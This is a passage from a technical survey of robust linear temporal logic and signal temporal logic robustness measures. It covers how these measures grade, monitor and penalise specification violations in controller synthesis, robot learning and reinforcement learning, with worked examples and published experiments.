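| 0000 | never holds | is never cold |

Tabuada and Neider call these five cases canonical. They note that the truth of □p depends on how often p holds and fails, not on the order, so rearranging the steps of a trace doesn't change the verdict. The number of times a state repeats in a row also doesn't affect the truth of a formula built only from "always" and "eventually". Rearranging steps and deleting repeats therefore reduces every trace of p to one of five forms, which are the five grades: always true, false once and then true forever, alternating forever, true once and then false forever, or always false.

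The other connectives follow from the order of the grades. "A and B" has the lower of the two grades, and "A or B" has the higher. "Not A" is 1111 if A has any grade below 1111, because those grades all count as false, and 0000 otherwise. Some many-valued logics give "A and B" a lower value than either part when both parts fail. Tabuada and Neider reject this because if p and q each fail only finitely often, so does "p and q". As a result, a system that violates ten rules can have the same grade as one that violates a single rule.

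"Eventually p" has only the values 1111 and 0000, since there is only one way for p never to happen. As a result, □¬a ("always not a") and ¬◇a ("not eventually a") are equivalent in LTL but not in rLTL, where □¬a has five possible values and ¬◇a has two. Anevlavis and colleagues found a similar problem with "weak until", which means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never comes. LTL has two equivalent ways to define this operator, but only one keeps the intended meaning in rLTL. Engineers using rLTL do not have to supply numbers, but they do have to choose carefully between formulas that are equivalent in LTL.

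### When the assumption fails

In rLTL, the implication A → B has grade 1111 if the grade of B is at least as high as the grade of A. Otherwise it has the grade of B. The table applies this rule to □a → □g, where a is what the environment should do and g is what the controller should do.

| Assumption □a | Guarantee □g | LTL | rLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| always holds (1111) | fails once (0111) | false | 0111 |
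| fails once (0111) | fails three times (0111) | true | 1111 |
| fails once (0111) | fails at every second step, forever (0011) | true | 0011 |
| fails at every second step, forever (0011) | fails at every second step, forever (0011) | true | 1111 |
| never holds (0000) | never holds (0000) | true | 1111 |

A controller that achieves 1111 on every trace meets four requirements. If a always holds, so does g. If a fails only finitely often, so does g, which is the recovery requirement that RATSY enforces. If a holds infinitely often, so does g, and if a holds at least once, so does g. A value below 1111 gives the grade of the guarantee that the controller still achieved.

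Suppose the two-client arbiter's clients clash only at steps 10 and 50 of an infinite run with a request at every step. If the arbiter drops one request at each clash and carries on, the assumption and the guarantee both have grade 0111, so the implication has grade 1111. If it stops granting for good at step 10, the guarantee has grade 0001, and so does the implication. The ratio of error counts ranks these two arbiters in the same order. Like the plain ratio, rLTL gives the same value to an arbiter that issues both grants at each clash and one that drops a request.

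The first bit of an rLTL implication can be 0 when the LTL implication is true, as the third row of the table shows, so the measure is not sound in that sense. This is deliberate. Tabuada and Neider had stated that the first bit always equals the LTL verdict. Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018) corrected this in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*. They make the two match by writing "not A, or B" instead of A → B, but this brings back the loophole that rLTL was meant to close. If A fails even once, "not A" has the value 1111, and so does the whole formula, whatever the controller does.

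A controller can also exploit the graded implication. If its guarantee has grade 0011, it can raise the implication's value to 1111 by making the environment violate an assumption more often, until the assumption's grade also drops to 0011. The coach in Bloem and colleagues' example could therefore still benefit from injuring a player.

The grades add little for GR(1) specifications, which consist largely of □◇ formulas, because these formulas have only three possible values. □◇p is 1111 if p keeps recurring, 0001 if p holds at least once but eventually stops, and 0000 if p never holds. Suppose the vacuum robot must keep visiting five rooms on the assumption that all five doors keep opening. If one door opens once and then stays shut, the assumption has grade 0001, and the robot gets full value for visiting each room once and then stopping. If that door never opens, the robot has no obligations.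 The robot could still have to do more under a measure that counts fulfilled guarantees.

### Requests that nobody answers

Tabuada and Neider treat the formula □(r → ◇g), "every request is eventually granted", as a key test case because it is so common. Its lower grades match fairness conditions that computer scientists already use. The last column of the table adds an invented example, an arbiter that never grants anything, and shows how a client must behave for the arbiter to get each grade.

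| Value | What is still true | Client of an arbiter that never grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | Every request is followed by a grant | never asks |
| 0111 | If requests recur forever, so do grants (strong fairness) | asks once and gives up |
| 0011 | If the client asks at every step from some point on, grants recur forever (weak fairness) | asks at every second step, forever |
| 0001 | If the client asks at every step from the start, it gets at least one grant | asks at every step except the first |
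| 0000 | None of these | asks at every step |

Tabuada and Neider take the match with the fairness conditions as strong evidence that their truth values are natural. But the example also shows a weakness, since the arbiter behaves the same way in all five rows and its grade depends entirely on how persistent the client is. Two controllers' grades for this formula are therefore comparable only if both controllers face the same pattern of requests.

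### Checking a system against the grades

To verify a system, a tool translates the formula into an automaton and uses it to check every possible run of a model of the system. For a formula with n distinct subformulas, the automaton has on the order of 2ⁿ states in LTL and 5ⁿ in rLTL. With ten subformulas, that is about a thousand states in LTL and nearly ten million in rLTL.

Anevlavis and colleagues reduced the bound to 3ⁿ, or about 59,000 states in this example, for a large class of formulas. The class includes all 97 formulas in a well-known survey of specification patterns by Matthew Dwyer and others, but excludes formulas in which a nested implication has "always", or the related operator "release", on its left side. Their tool, Evrostos, computes the four bits with at most four ordinary LTL checks, starting with the weakest formula and stopping at the first failure. It took 66 seconds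 on average over 24 checks of an air traffic control model, compared with 26 seconds for LTL.

The researchers also tested the tool on a model of an aircraft's wheel brakes. The guarantee is that the brakes never act on a rolling wheel unless the pilot is pressing the pedal, and the assumption is that electrical power and hydraulic supplies are always normal. The researchers added a fault that made the pedal sensor keep missing some presses, and let the power fail finitely often. The LTL specification was true because the power failures made the assumption false. In rLTL, the assumption had grade 0111 and the guarantee 0011, so the specification had grade 0011. An engineer could also have found the fault with LTL by checking the guarantee separately, but the result would have been "false", the same as after a single failure.

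In another experiment, Anevlavis and colleagues graded 160 formulas from a verification competition.

| Value | Formulas | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 86 | 53.75% |
| 0111 | 22 | 13.75% |
| 0011 | 41 | 25.625% |
| 0001 | 7 | 4.375% |
| 0000 | 4 | 2.5% |

They conclude that violated specifications rarely fail catastrophically, since a weaker version usually holds. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the lowest grades are so extreme. For the rule "the robot never hits a wall", 0000 would require a collision at every step of an infinite run. The most common grade among the violated formulas, 0011, covers anything from a system that fails once a year to one that works only once a year. All four formulas with the value 0000 were of a kind that has no weakened versions.

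### Controllers that use the environment's mistakes

Synthesis for rLTL takes doubly exponential time, as it does for LTL. In Tabuada and Neider's version, the engineer chooses a grade and the algorithm looks for a controller that achieves at least that grade against every environment. The engineer can repeat this with different grades to find the highest one achievable. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022), in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, object that such a controller need not do better when the environment allows it.

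In their example, the controller and the environment move a token between numbered positions, and the specification is □p. The controller starts at position 0 and can move to position 1, where the environment chooses between 2 and 4. From 2, the controller can ensure at best that p keeps recurring (0011). From 4, it can move to 5 and stay there, with p true from then on (0111), or it can return to 0. A hostile environment always chooses 2, so the best grade the controller can ensure from the start is 0011. If the environment mistakenly chooses 4, a controller built for this grade may return to 0 instead of securing 0111.

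An adaptive strategy moves to 5 instead. More generally, it achieves the best grade still possible after any sequence of moves, including those a hostile environment would never have played. To compute one, Nayak and colleagues solve a separate game for each grade to find the situations in which the controller can force at least that grade. While running, the controller keeps track of the situation and follows the strategy for the highest grade it can currently force. Each mistake by the environment raises that grade, which can happen at most four times because there are only five grades.

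The controller could also move straight from 0 to 2. This strategy is adaptive too, but it never gives the environment a chance to make a mistake. Going through position 1 is just as good in the worst case and sometimes better. Nayak and colleagues call an adaptive strategy strongly adaptive if it also makes the most of such chances. An adaptive strategy always exists, but a strongly adaptive one may not, so the algorithm first checks whether there is one. Computing either kind also takes doubly exponential time.

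Adaptive strategies keep a controller from idling needlessly only when acting would raise the grade. A controller that can force 0111 but not 1111 gets the same grade whether it fails once or a million times.

### One failure or a million

Anevlavis and colleagues acknowledge that rLTL distinguishes only zero, finitely many and infinitely many violations. rLTL therefore shares the weakness of RATSY's requirement, and an arbiter that drops a million requests after one clash and then recovers still gets 1111. The grades can also rank systems in an order few engineers would choose. A fridge that is warm for a century and then works forever gets 0111, while one that warms up for a second every ten years, forever, gets the lower grade 0011.

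The problem is most serious when a single failure does irreversible harm. If a mine pump runs in methane for one step, causes an explosion and never runs again, it has violated "never pump in methane" only once, which is grade 0111, the mildest violation. The counting argument for the five grades establishes only what "always" and "eventually" can distinguish, not which failures matter most. The physical size of a breach does not affect the grade either, because a proposition such as "the car is in its lane" is false whether the car is a centimetre or three metres outside.

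Long waits are another gap, since a grant that comes after a million steps still fully satisfies □(r → ◇g). Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2018), in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics*, address it by combining rLTL with Prompt-LTL, a logic whose "prompt eventually" operator requires an event within k steps. Suppose two computers must synchronise their data at least every k steps. The combined logic gives the following grades:

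- 1111 if they always synchronise in time.
- 0111 if they do so from some point on.
- 0011 if they keep synchronising forever, but the gaps are again and again longer than k.
- 0001 if they synchronise at least once but eventually stop.

Only the top two grades depend on k, so the logic does not distinguish gaps of k + 1 steps from gaps that grow without limit. It also has no implication, so engineers cannot use it to write "assumption implies guarantee". Neider and colleagues left implication out to keep the logic's problems solvable by algorithm. A second combination adds regular expressions to rLTL, so it can grade rules that LTL cannot express, such as "p holds at every even step". Verification and synthesis have the same order of complexity for both combinations as for LTL. Neider and colleagues left open whether this also holds for a logic with all three features.

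Some requirements concern what a system could do rather than what it does. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (Nayak, Neider and colleagues, 2022) extends the five grades to logics that describe all the possible futures of a system. In its example, an office robot must always be able to return to its dock in one step, assuming people never visit the dock. If people visit it a few times and then stop, the robot may lose this ability for a while but must eventually regain it for good. Verifying such a formula takes polynomial time, as it does without the grades.

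### What a finite run can settle

A monitor has only a finite part of the trace, so it can report only what is already certain. For rLTL, Mascle and colleagues set each of the four bits to 1 or 0 if it will have that value however the run continues, and to "?" if it could still be either.

Their example is a drone that must always fly stably. Before take-off, the monitor's output is ????. If the take-off is shaky, the output becomes 0???, since "always stable" is now false. Once the drone steadies itself, the output is 0??1, because it has now been stable at least once. An LTL monitor would have reported a violation at the first wobble and nothing after that. But the rLTL output also stays at 0??1 from then on, whether the drone flies perfectly or keeps wobbling. The two middle bits depend on the infinite future, so no finite run can determine them. Mascle and colleagues prove that a monitor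 can never output 0011 or 0001, for any formula.

They compared the two kinds of monitor on the 97 formulas from Dwyer's survey.

| | LTL | rLTL |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas that can be monitored | 54 of 97 | 97 of 97 |
| Largest monitor | 6 states | 8 states |
| Typical time to build one | 0.1 s | 2.6 s |

A formula can be monitored in this sense if every run has some continuation that produces a definite result. In LTL that result must be true or false, while in rLTL it is enough to settle one of the four bits, which is much easier. For example, no LTL monitor can reach a verdict on □◇s, "s keeps recurring". An rLTL monitor can output ???1 once s has first occurred, so the formula counts as monitorable, although this output doesn't indicate whether s will recur. The rLTL monitors did have more possible outputs than the LTL monitors for 76 of the 97 formulas.

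Monitoring works worst for the implication, the formula rLTL was designed for. Take □a → □g, and suppose a and g have each held at least once. The output is then ???1 and never changes, because the final value could always still be 0001 or 1111. It is 0001 if the guarantee never holds again while the assumption always does, and 1111 if the assumption keeps failing while the guarantee holds from then on. An arbiter that has dropped half its requests therefore gets the same output as one that has served them all. An engineer can avoid this by monitoring the assumption and the guarantee separately.

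Mascle and colleagues suggest giving the end of the run a special role, for instance by reporting what the grade would be if the last state lasted forever. The drone with the shaky take-off would then get 0111. But the grade of any flight with both stable and unstable steps would depend only on its last step, with 0111 for a stable one and 0001 for an unstable one. A drone that wobbled for an hour and steadied itself in the final second would therefore get a better grade than one that flew well for an hour and wobbled in the final second.

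The experiments above used formulas and hand-built models, not trained policies. To determine the full grade of a trained policy, an engineer would need a model of the policy and its environment that covers their infinite behaviour. Without one, the engineer has only finite rollouts. For a rule of the form "always p", every rollout in which p holds at some steps and fails at others gets the result 0??1, however long or large the breach.

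## A robot that must visit two regions: violation measured as distance

Signal temporal logic (STL) uses inequalities such as "distance ≥ 2 m" where robust LTL uses true-or-false propositions. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals. Its temporal operators have time limits. For example, □[0,10] p means that p holds throughout the next ten seconds, and ◇[0,4] p means that p holds at some moment in the next four. A rollout long enough to cover these limits fully determines the result.

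Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied a simulated robot that starts midway between two small circular regions and must keep visiting both. The specification is □[0,6](◇[0,4] in region 1 ∧ ◇[0,4] in region 2), which means that at every moment of the first six seconds, the robot must reach each region within the next four seconds. A run therefore lasts ten seconds.

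### From margins to a score

In 2010, Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler published the usual rules for computing the robustness value of a trace. The rules start with the margin of each inequality and combine these margins according to the structure of the formula.

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x), the margin at that moment |
| not A | the value of A with its sign changed |
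| A and B | the lower of the two values |
| A or B | the higher of the two values |
| always A | the lowest value of A in the time window |
| eventually A | the highest value of A in the time window |

The value of "A until B" is the highest score of any moment in the window, where a moment's score is the lower of B's value at that moment and A's lowest value up to then.

In the robot's task, each region has a radius of 0.2, and the margin is 0.2 minus the robot's distance from the region's centre. The centres are 1.41 apart and the robot starts midway between them, 0.71 from each, so its starting margin for each region is −0.51. The table gives the values for four simple behaviours.

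| Behaviour | Region 1 | Region 2 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits both centres in time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Never moves | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Shuttles between the centre of region 1 and the start | 0.2 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Goes to the centre of region 1 and stays there | 0.2 | −1.21 | −1.21 |

The last row has the lowest score, although that robot serves one region and the idle robot serves none. This ranking is correct if severity means distance from satisfying the whole task, but an engineer who values partial service would reverse it.

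The robustness value is sound, although a value of exactly zero does not distinguish "≥" from ">". If the margins are distances, the value's size also has a physical meaning, which Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) explain in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*. They use the robustness degree, the distance from a trace to the nearest trace with the opposite verdict. The absolute value of the robustness value never exceeds this distance. If the value is 0.2, any disturbance that moves the robot by less than 0.2 at every moment leaves the verdict unchanged.

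For a violation with a value of −0.51, the same inequality shows only that the path must change by at least 0.51 somewhere to satisfy the rule. The necessary change may be much larger. If the robot had to be in both regions at the same moment, standing midway between them would also score −0.51, even though no path could satisfy the rule because the regions do not overlap.

STL treats "A implies B" as "not A, or B", so the implication's value is the larger of B's value and the negative of A's value. Suppose a drone must always stay at least 2 m from a wall, on the assumption that the wind never exceeds 10 m/s. If the wind reaches 15 m/s and the drone hits the wall, the assumption scores −5 and the guarantee −2, so the implication scores +5, and a stronger wind would raise it further. LTL has the same loophole, but in STL the violation can also look like a comfortable safety margin, so engineers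 should again score the assumption and the guarantee separately.

### Duration and units

Suppose a delivery robot must always stay at least 2 m from people. Its robustness value is the lowest margin over the run, where the margin is its distance to the nearest person minus 2 m. A robot that is 1.9 m from someone for a single step therefore scores −0.1, the same as one that stays at 1.9 m for the whole run. The margin also leaves out how fast the robot is approaching, which margins based on vehicle dynamics include.

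The choice of units causes a different problem. Exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s scores −1 when speed is measured in metres per second, but −3.6 when it is measured in kilometres per hour. If one robot comes 1.5 m too close to a person, it scores −1.5. If another keeps its distance but drives 1 m/s too fast, it scores better than the first when speed is in metres per second, but worse when speed is in kilometres per hour, even though neither run has changed.

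A common remedy is to scale the signals. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a robot whose position ranges from 0 to 10 and must exceed 5, and whose battery level ranges from 0 to 100 and must exceed 30. At position 6, the combined score is 1 for every whole-number battery level from 31 to 100, so it doesn't distinguish a battery barely above its threshold from a full one. They recommend scaling all signals to the interval from −1 to 1.

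Scaling can also mislead. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2025) consider a car that must either stay below a speed of 50 for ten seconds or exceed 2,700 engine revolutions per minute within thirty seconds. If the car's top speed is 5, the speed margin is 45, which is also the value of the whole requirement. Dividing 45 by 2,100, the largest possible margin in the formula, gives 0.02, as though the car had barely complied. Peltomäki and Porres instead divide by the largest possible margin of the inequality that determined the result, which gives 45/50 = 0.9. Their scaled score is designed for finding inputs that violate a requirement, and it cannot rank violations because it is zero for all of them.

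The ranges also determine how much a violation of one rule counts relative to a violation of another. If the robot's speed range doubles because a designer fits a faster motor, the same excess speed counts half as much relative to the same intrusion on a person's space. *Video2STL* (2026), a method for training robots with STL rewards, takes the scale from data instead. It divides each formula's robustness value by a typical size for that formula, then applies the function tanh to keep the result between −1 and 1. This prevents one formula from dominating the reward, but it also shrinks the differences between serious violations. A breach of twice the typical size scores −0.96, and one of four times the typical size scores −1.00.

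### The shadowing problem

The robot that shuttles between region 1 and its starting point has completed half of its task, but it gets the same score as the robot that never moves. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. When several requirements must hold together, improving any of them except the worst leaves the score unchanged. If a learning algorithm uses the score as its reward, visiting region 1 alone does not increase that reward.

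In a ten-second run with a step every 0.02 seconds, the score likewise usually depends on one margin at one of about 500 steps. In *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024) call dependence on a single moment "locality" and dependence on a single subformula "masking".

They show the effect with an optimiser that tries to satisfy five requirements. When all five must hold, it raises the lowest score until another becomes the lowest, and it takes many rounds to get them all above zero. When any one of the five is enough, it keeps raising the score that was highest at the start, so it can fail if that requirement is impossible, even though another could have been satisfied.

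Shadowing also affects how violations are ranked after training, because the score, as in robust LTL, does not depend on how many rules are broken.

### Six desirable properties

Varnai and Dimarogonas list six properties that a better rule for "and" would have. That rule also determines the rules for the other operators, because "always" is an "and" over all moments, and "or" and "eventually" come from "and" and "always" by changing signs.

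| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Soundness | The sign of the score agrees with the verdict |
| Idempotence and commutativity | Combining equal scores gives that same score, and the order of the terms is irrelevant |
| Weak smoothness | The score has no jumps, and its slope changes continuously wherever one term is the unique lowest |
| Shadow-lifting | When all terms are equal, raising any one of them raises the score |
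| Boundedness | The score lies between the lowest and the highest term |
| Scale-invariance | Multiplying every term by the same positive factor multiplies the score by that factor |

Scale-invariance does not solve the units problem, because converting only the speeds to kilometres per hour multiplies some terms and not others.

The minimum fails shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas also mark it as failing weak smoothness, but it passes by their own definition, because where one term is uniquely lowest, the minimum equals that term at all nearby points.

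Weak smoothness makes an exception for ties because, as Varnai and Dimarogonas prove, no "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. Here, A(a, b) is the combined score of two requirements whose scores are a and b.

1. Fix any b above zero. When a is slightly below zero, soundness makes A(a, b) negative, and when a is slightly above zero, A(a, b) cannot be negative. A smooth function has no jumps, so A(0, b) = 0.
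2. This holds for every positive b, however small. As b rises from zero with a fixed at zero, the score therefore does not change, and its slope in that direction at the point (0, 0) is zero.
3. The same argument with a and b exchanged shows that the slope in the other direction is zero as well.
4. A smooth function with both slopes equal to zero is flat at that point. For a small number ε, A(ε, ε) must then be negligible compared with ε.
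5. Idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, which is a contradiction.

The conflict arises exactly at the boundary between satisfaction and violation, where the measure matters most. A designer has to give up one of the three properties.

Many tools give up soundness because training by gradient descent works better with smooth functions. They replace the maximum of n values with (1/β) · log(e^(βv₁) + … + e^(βvₙ)). *ScanSTL* (2026) notes that this exceeds the true maximum by at most log(n)/β. The error can be large for long windows. A four-second window with a step every 0.02 seconds contains 201 values, so with β = 10 the error can reach 0.53. The robot that never moves would then score +0.02 for "eventually visit region 1", although it stays at least half a unit from the region's edge. A larger β reduces the error but brings back the shadowing. *STLCG++* (2025) describes making the approximation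 more exact towards the end of training, a common compromise in deep learning.

*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) uses approximations that never exceed the true minimum or maximum. This preserves soundness for positive scores, which still guarantee satisfaction, but a trace that narrowly satisfies the formula may get a negative score.

Uzun and colleagues keep soundness and smoothness but give up exact idempotence. Their "and" uses generalised means with a small constant that smooths the kink at zero. With a constant of 0.01, two requirements that each score 1 combine to 0.90, and two that each score 0.1 combine to only 0.02. The sign is right, but scores near the boundary shrink proportionally much more than others, so their sizes are hard to interpret as distances.

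### When repairing a rule lowers the score

Varnai and Dimarogonas constructed a measure that has all six properties. When at least one requirement fails, the measure is a weighted average in which the worst term has the most weight and the weights of the other terms fall rapidly as those terms improve. A parameter ν controls how close the result is to the minimum.

They also point out that a measure with all six properties cannot be monotone, so improving one requirement can lower the overall score. To see why, suppose the first requirement scores close to zero and the second scores 1. By boundedness, the combined score is no lower than the first score, whether the first is slightly negative or slightly positive. Weak smoothness requires the same slope on both sides of zero, and only a slope of 1 fits both cases. A tiny breach of size δ therefore gives a combined score of about −δ.

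By scale-invariance, we can now divide every score by δ. When one requirement scores −1 and the other scores the very large number 1/δ, the combined score is about −1. By idempotence, the combined score is also −1 when both requirements score −1, and by shadow-lifting it rises when one of them starts to improve. So if one requirement stays at −1 while the other improves from −1 to 1/δ, the combined score must first rise and later fall back to about −1.

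The table compares three measures as one requirement's score stays at −1 and the other's gradually improves. The last column uses ν = 3, as in the 2020 experiment.

| Second requirement | Minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.6 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.92 |
| 0, just satisfied | −1 | −0.50 | −0.97 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

When two runs have the same worst breach, the new measure rates a run that breaks both rules as a milder violation than one that breaks only one. This may do little harm during training, since the score still rewards repairing the worst breach, but it makes the measure a poor choice for ranking violations. The minimum never reverses the ranking in this way, though it also gives no credit for repairing the lesser breach.

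### Averages and time

The arithmetic-geometric mean of Mehdipour and colleagues uses the scores of all the requirements. If any requirement in an "and" fails, the combined score is the average of all the scores, with positive ones counted as zero. If all m requirements hold, the combined score is the m-th root of the product of (1 + score), minus 1. For example, two requirements that score 0.2 and 1 have a combined score of 0.55, while two that each score 0.2 have a combined score of 0.2. The minimum is 0.2 in both cases. "Always" works in the same way over time steps. The measure is sound and removes the shadowing, but it is discontinuous at the boundary. If one requirement scores 1 and the other rises from just below zero to just above it, the combined score jumps from 0 to 0.41.

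The discrete average of Lindemann and Dimarogonas is simpler. It keeps the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "eventually", but turns "always" into a plain average over time. They wanted to make control problems quick to solve. A positive average does not guarantee that the controller satisfies the formula, so they add separate constraints to ensure it. Donzé and Maler also defined a time robustness, which measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. A robot that arrives half a second after its deadline scores −0.5, however far away it was when the deadline passed. For an "always" rule, time robustness records the length of the longest breach.

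The following invented example applies these measures, without scaling, to the 2 m rule. Each run lasts ten seconds and has 100 steps, and the robot stays 3 m away except during the breach.

| Run | Worst moment | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Plain average | Longest breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m too close for one step | −0.1 | −0.001 | 0.989 | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 m too close throughout | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 10 s |
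| Collision, 2 m too close for one step | −2 | −0.02 | 0.97 | 0.1 s |

Unlike the minimum, the arithmetic-geometric mean gives the first two runs different scores. But it rates a collision as one-fifth as severe as staying 10 cm too close throughout. The plain average is positive for the collision run because the 99 safe steps outweigh the collision. Time robustness distinguishes the first two runs but gives a collision the same score as a brief 10 cm intrusion. Only the minimum, which scores a run by its worst moment, ranks the collision as the most severe. Comparing runs by their worst moment, and by duration only when those are equal, would put all three in the order most engineers would want. People who write driving rules face a similar choice between the maximum and the sum.

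Averaging can also obscure a near miss in a run that satisfies its specification. *RRT^η* (2026), which presents a motion planner that uses the arithmetic-geometric mean, describes a path that passes an obstacle with a margin of 0.1 and reaches its target with a margin of 0.9. The minimum of the two margins is 0.1, while their arithmetic-geometric mean is 0.45. The mean is better for guiding the planner towards the centre of the target, but it shows less clearly how close the robot came to the obstacle.

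### The 2020 experiment

Varnai and Dimarogonas used the two-region task to compare the minimum, the arithmetic-geometric mean and their new measure as rewards. The learning algorithm repeatedly tested random variations of the current controller in simulation and moved towards those that performed best. It penalised negative scores, and the goal was to reach a robustness value of at least 0.05 with as little energy as possible.

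The robot can satisfy the specification by crossing between the regions every two seconds, for example by reaching region 1 at second 2, region 2 at second 4, region 1 again at second 6 and region 2 at second 8. Waiting in region 2 from second 4 to second 6 would save one crossing but leave only one second for each of the two crossings. That is too little time, because a crossing with the required margin is 1.11 units long and the robot's top speed is 1 unit per second.

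At top speed, the plan with the wait misses the regions by only 0.007. The robustness value would therefore make the run look almost perfect, although no small adjustment to the plan can make it succeed. This value measures how far the path is from one that satisfies the specification, which is a poor guide to how much the controller has to change.

The experiment had three levels of guidance, in which a feedback controller pushed the robot towards a good timetable strongly, weakly or not at all. Each combination of measure and guidance had 25 runs, and the table shows how many of them found a feasible solution.

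| Measure | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New measure | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, those using the new measure reached satisfaction 20–25% faster than those using the minimum, which fits the idea that removing the shadowing helps a learner. But without guidance, 21 runs succeeded with the minimum and 15 with the new measure, so the new measure may have been less reliable. With so few runs, chance could also explain that difference.

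The poor results of the arithmetic-geometric mean surprised Varnai and Dimarogonas, who suggest that its jumps do not suit the learning algorithm and that it rewards improvements so strongly that the robot settles for an infeasible plan. Its rule for "eventually" may also contribute, because it averages the positive margins over the window and so rewards a long stay in a region, like the one in the plan with the two-second wait, more than a brief visit.

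The experiment used one small task with a fixed starting point and simple dynamics, and the algorithm learned a set of control signals, not a neural network. It is good evidence that the choice of measure can change what a controller learns, but weak evidence about which measure is best.

### Comparisons since 2025

Researchers have since compared the new measure with others on neural networks, mostly using images. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with penalties based on several logics, then used a verifier to check whether each rule held for every small alteration of a test image. Their logic, QLL, uses the smooth logarithmic formula for "and" and gives up idempotence. The table shows the share of images for which the verifier proved the rule.

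| Rule for the classifier | No logic | Varnai and Dimarogonas's measure | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct class scores above a threshold | 2.0% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Clothing never scores below footwear, or the reverse | 19.0% | 25.8% | 87.2% |
| A die shows exactly one of each pair of opposite faces | 6.2% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| The correct class scores highest | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.0% |

The two logics tie on the first rule because it contains no "and" or "or". QLL does better when the rule combines several conditions, although both logics have shadow-lifting. A logic that uses the minimum reached 2.9% on the die and 0.0% on the last rule. Flinkow and colleagues take the results as support for shadow-lifting but acknowledge that the logics also differ in the range of their scores, which may matter more. They describe their experiments as purely demonstrative. None of the rules involves time,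 so the results may not apply to robots.

The clothing rule also shows that a failed search for violations is weak evidence that a rule holds. An automated attack on the network trained with Varnai and Dimarogonas's measure failed to break the rule on 99.8% of images. The verifier proved the rule for only 25.8% of the images it checked and ran out of time on 35.0%. The rule was false on the remaining 39.2%.

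Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, used computer-checked proofs to study the same family of logics and found none with all the properties they wanted. In Varnai and Dimarogonas's measure, "(A and B) and C" can differ from "A and (B and C)". Any idempotent "and" with shadow-lifting must have this dependence on grouping. Without it, the scores 1, 1 and 1.1 and the scores 1, 1.1 and 1.1 would both reduce to 1 and 1.1, although the second set should rank higher. As ν grows, the measure approaches the minimum, which avoids the grouping problem but loses shadow-lifting.

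*Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) cites an earlier comparison which concluded that the steepness of the penalty mattered more for learning than shadow-lifting did.

A robustness value may not be the best reward for tasks that unfold over time. The value of a long formula depends on what happened earlier in the run, so a policy that receives only the current state lacks information it needs. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) supplies this information with an automaton that tracks progress through the formula, and derives the rewards from the automaton. The resulting policies satisfied their specifications more often and achieved higher robustness values than policies trained with robustness as the reward.

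The training reward can therefore be a different function from the violation measure. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) trains policies with a smoothed robustness value, which provides useful gradients even when a run fails, and evaluates them with the exact robustness value.

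## Temporal-logic penalties in reinforcement learning

Robustness values need real-valued signals such as distances, but many rules for robots and cars concern events and their order, such as staying stopped at a red light until it turns green. Engineers can write these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL) and connect a monitor to the simulator. During training, each violation the monitor detects adds a cost or reduces the reward.

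### From a formula to a cost

Suppose a robot moves among coloured zones and must not enter a blue zone until it has reached a green one. A tool translates the formula "not blue until green" into an automaton with three states, which we can call waiting, released and violated. Manganaris and colleagues describe how a labelling function lists the true propositions at each step of a run, and the automaton changes state accordingly. From "waiting", it moves to "released" if the robot is in a green zone and to "violated" if the robot is in a blue one, and then stays in that state. As with the reward machines for STL, the policy receives the automaton's state as an extra input.

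The automaton determines when the robot breaks the rule, but the designer still has to choose the penalty. Suppose the robot never reaches green in a run of 100 steps, and is in a blue zone at step 10 and at steps 50 through 54.

| The monitor charges 1 for | Total cost | What the total measures |
|---|---|---|
| entering "violated" | 1 | whether the robot ever broke the rule |
| every step spent in "violated" | 91 | how early the first breach came |
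| every breach, resetting the automaton each time | 6 | how long the robot spent in forbidden zones |

### A budget for violations

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined PPO with one monitor per rule. Each monitor gives a preset penalty for a violation, and the method sums these penalties at each step to get a cost. Training then maximises the expected reward J_R while trying to keep the expected cost J_C within a limit d.

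To do this, the method puts a price λ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d). After each update of the policy, it also updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(measured average cost − d))

Here α is a small step size. With a violation limit of 10, an average violation of 14 and α = 0.01, the penalty weight rises by 0.04. When the average violation is below the limit, the weight falls and can reach zero. Further violations then add no penalty until the average exceeds the limit again.

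The expected cost is also discounted, so later violations count less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, a violation 460 steps into a run counts about one hundredth as much as one at the start.

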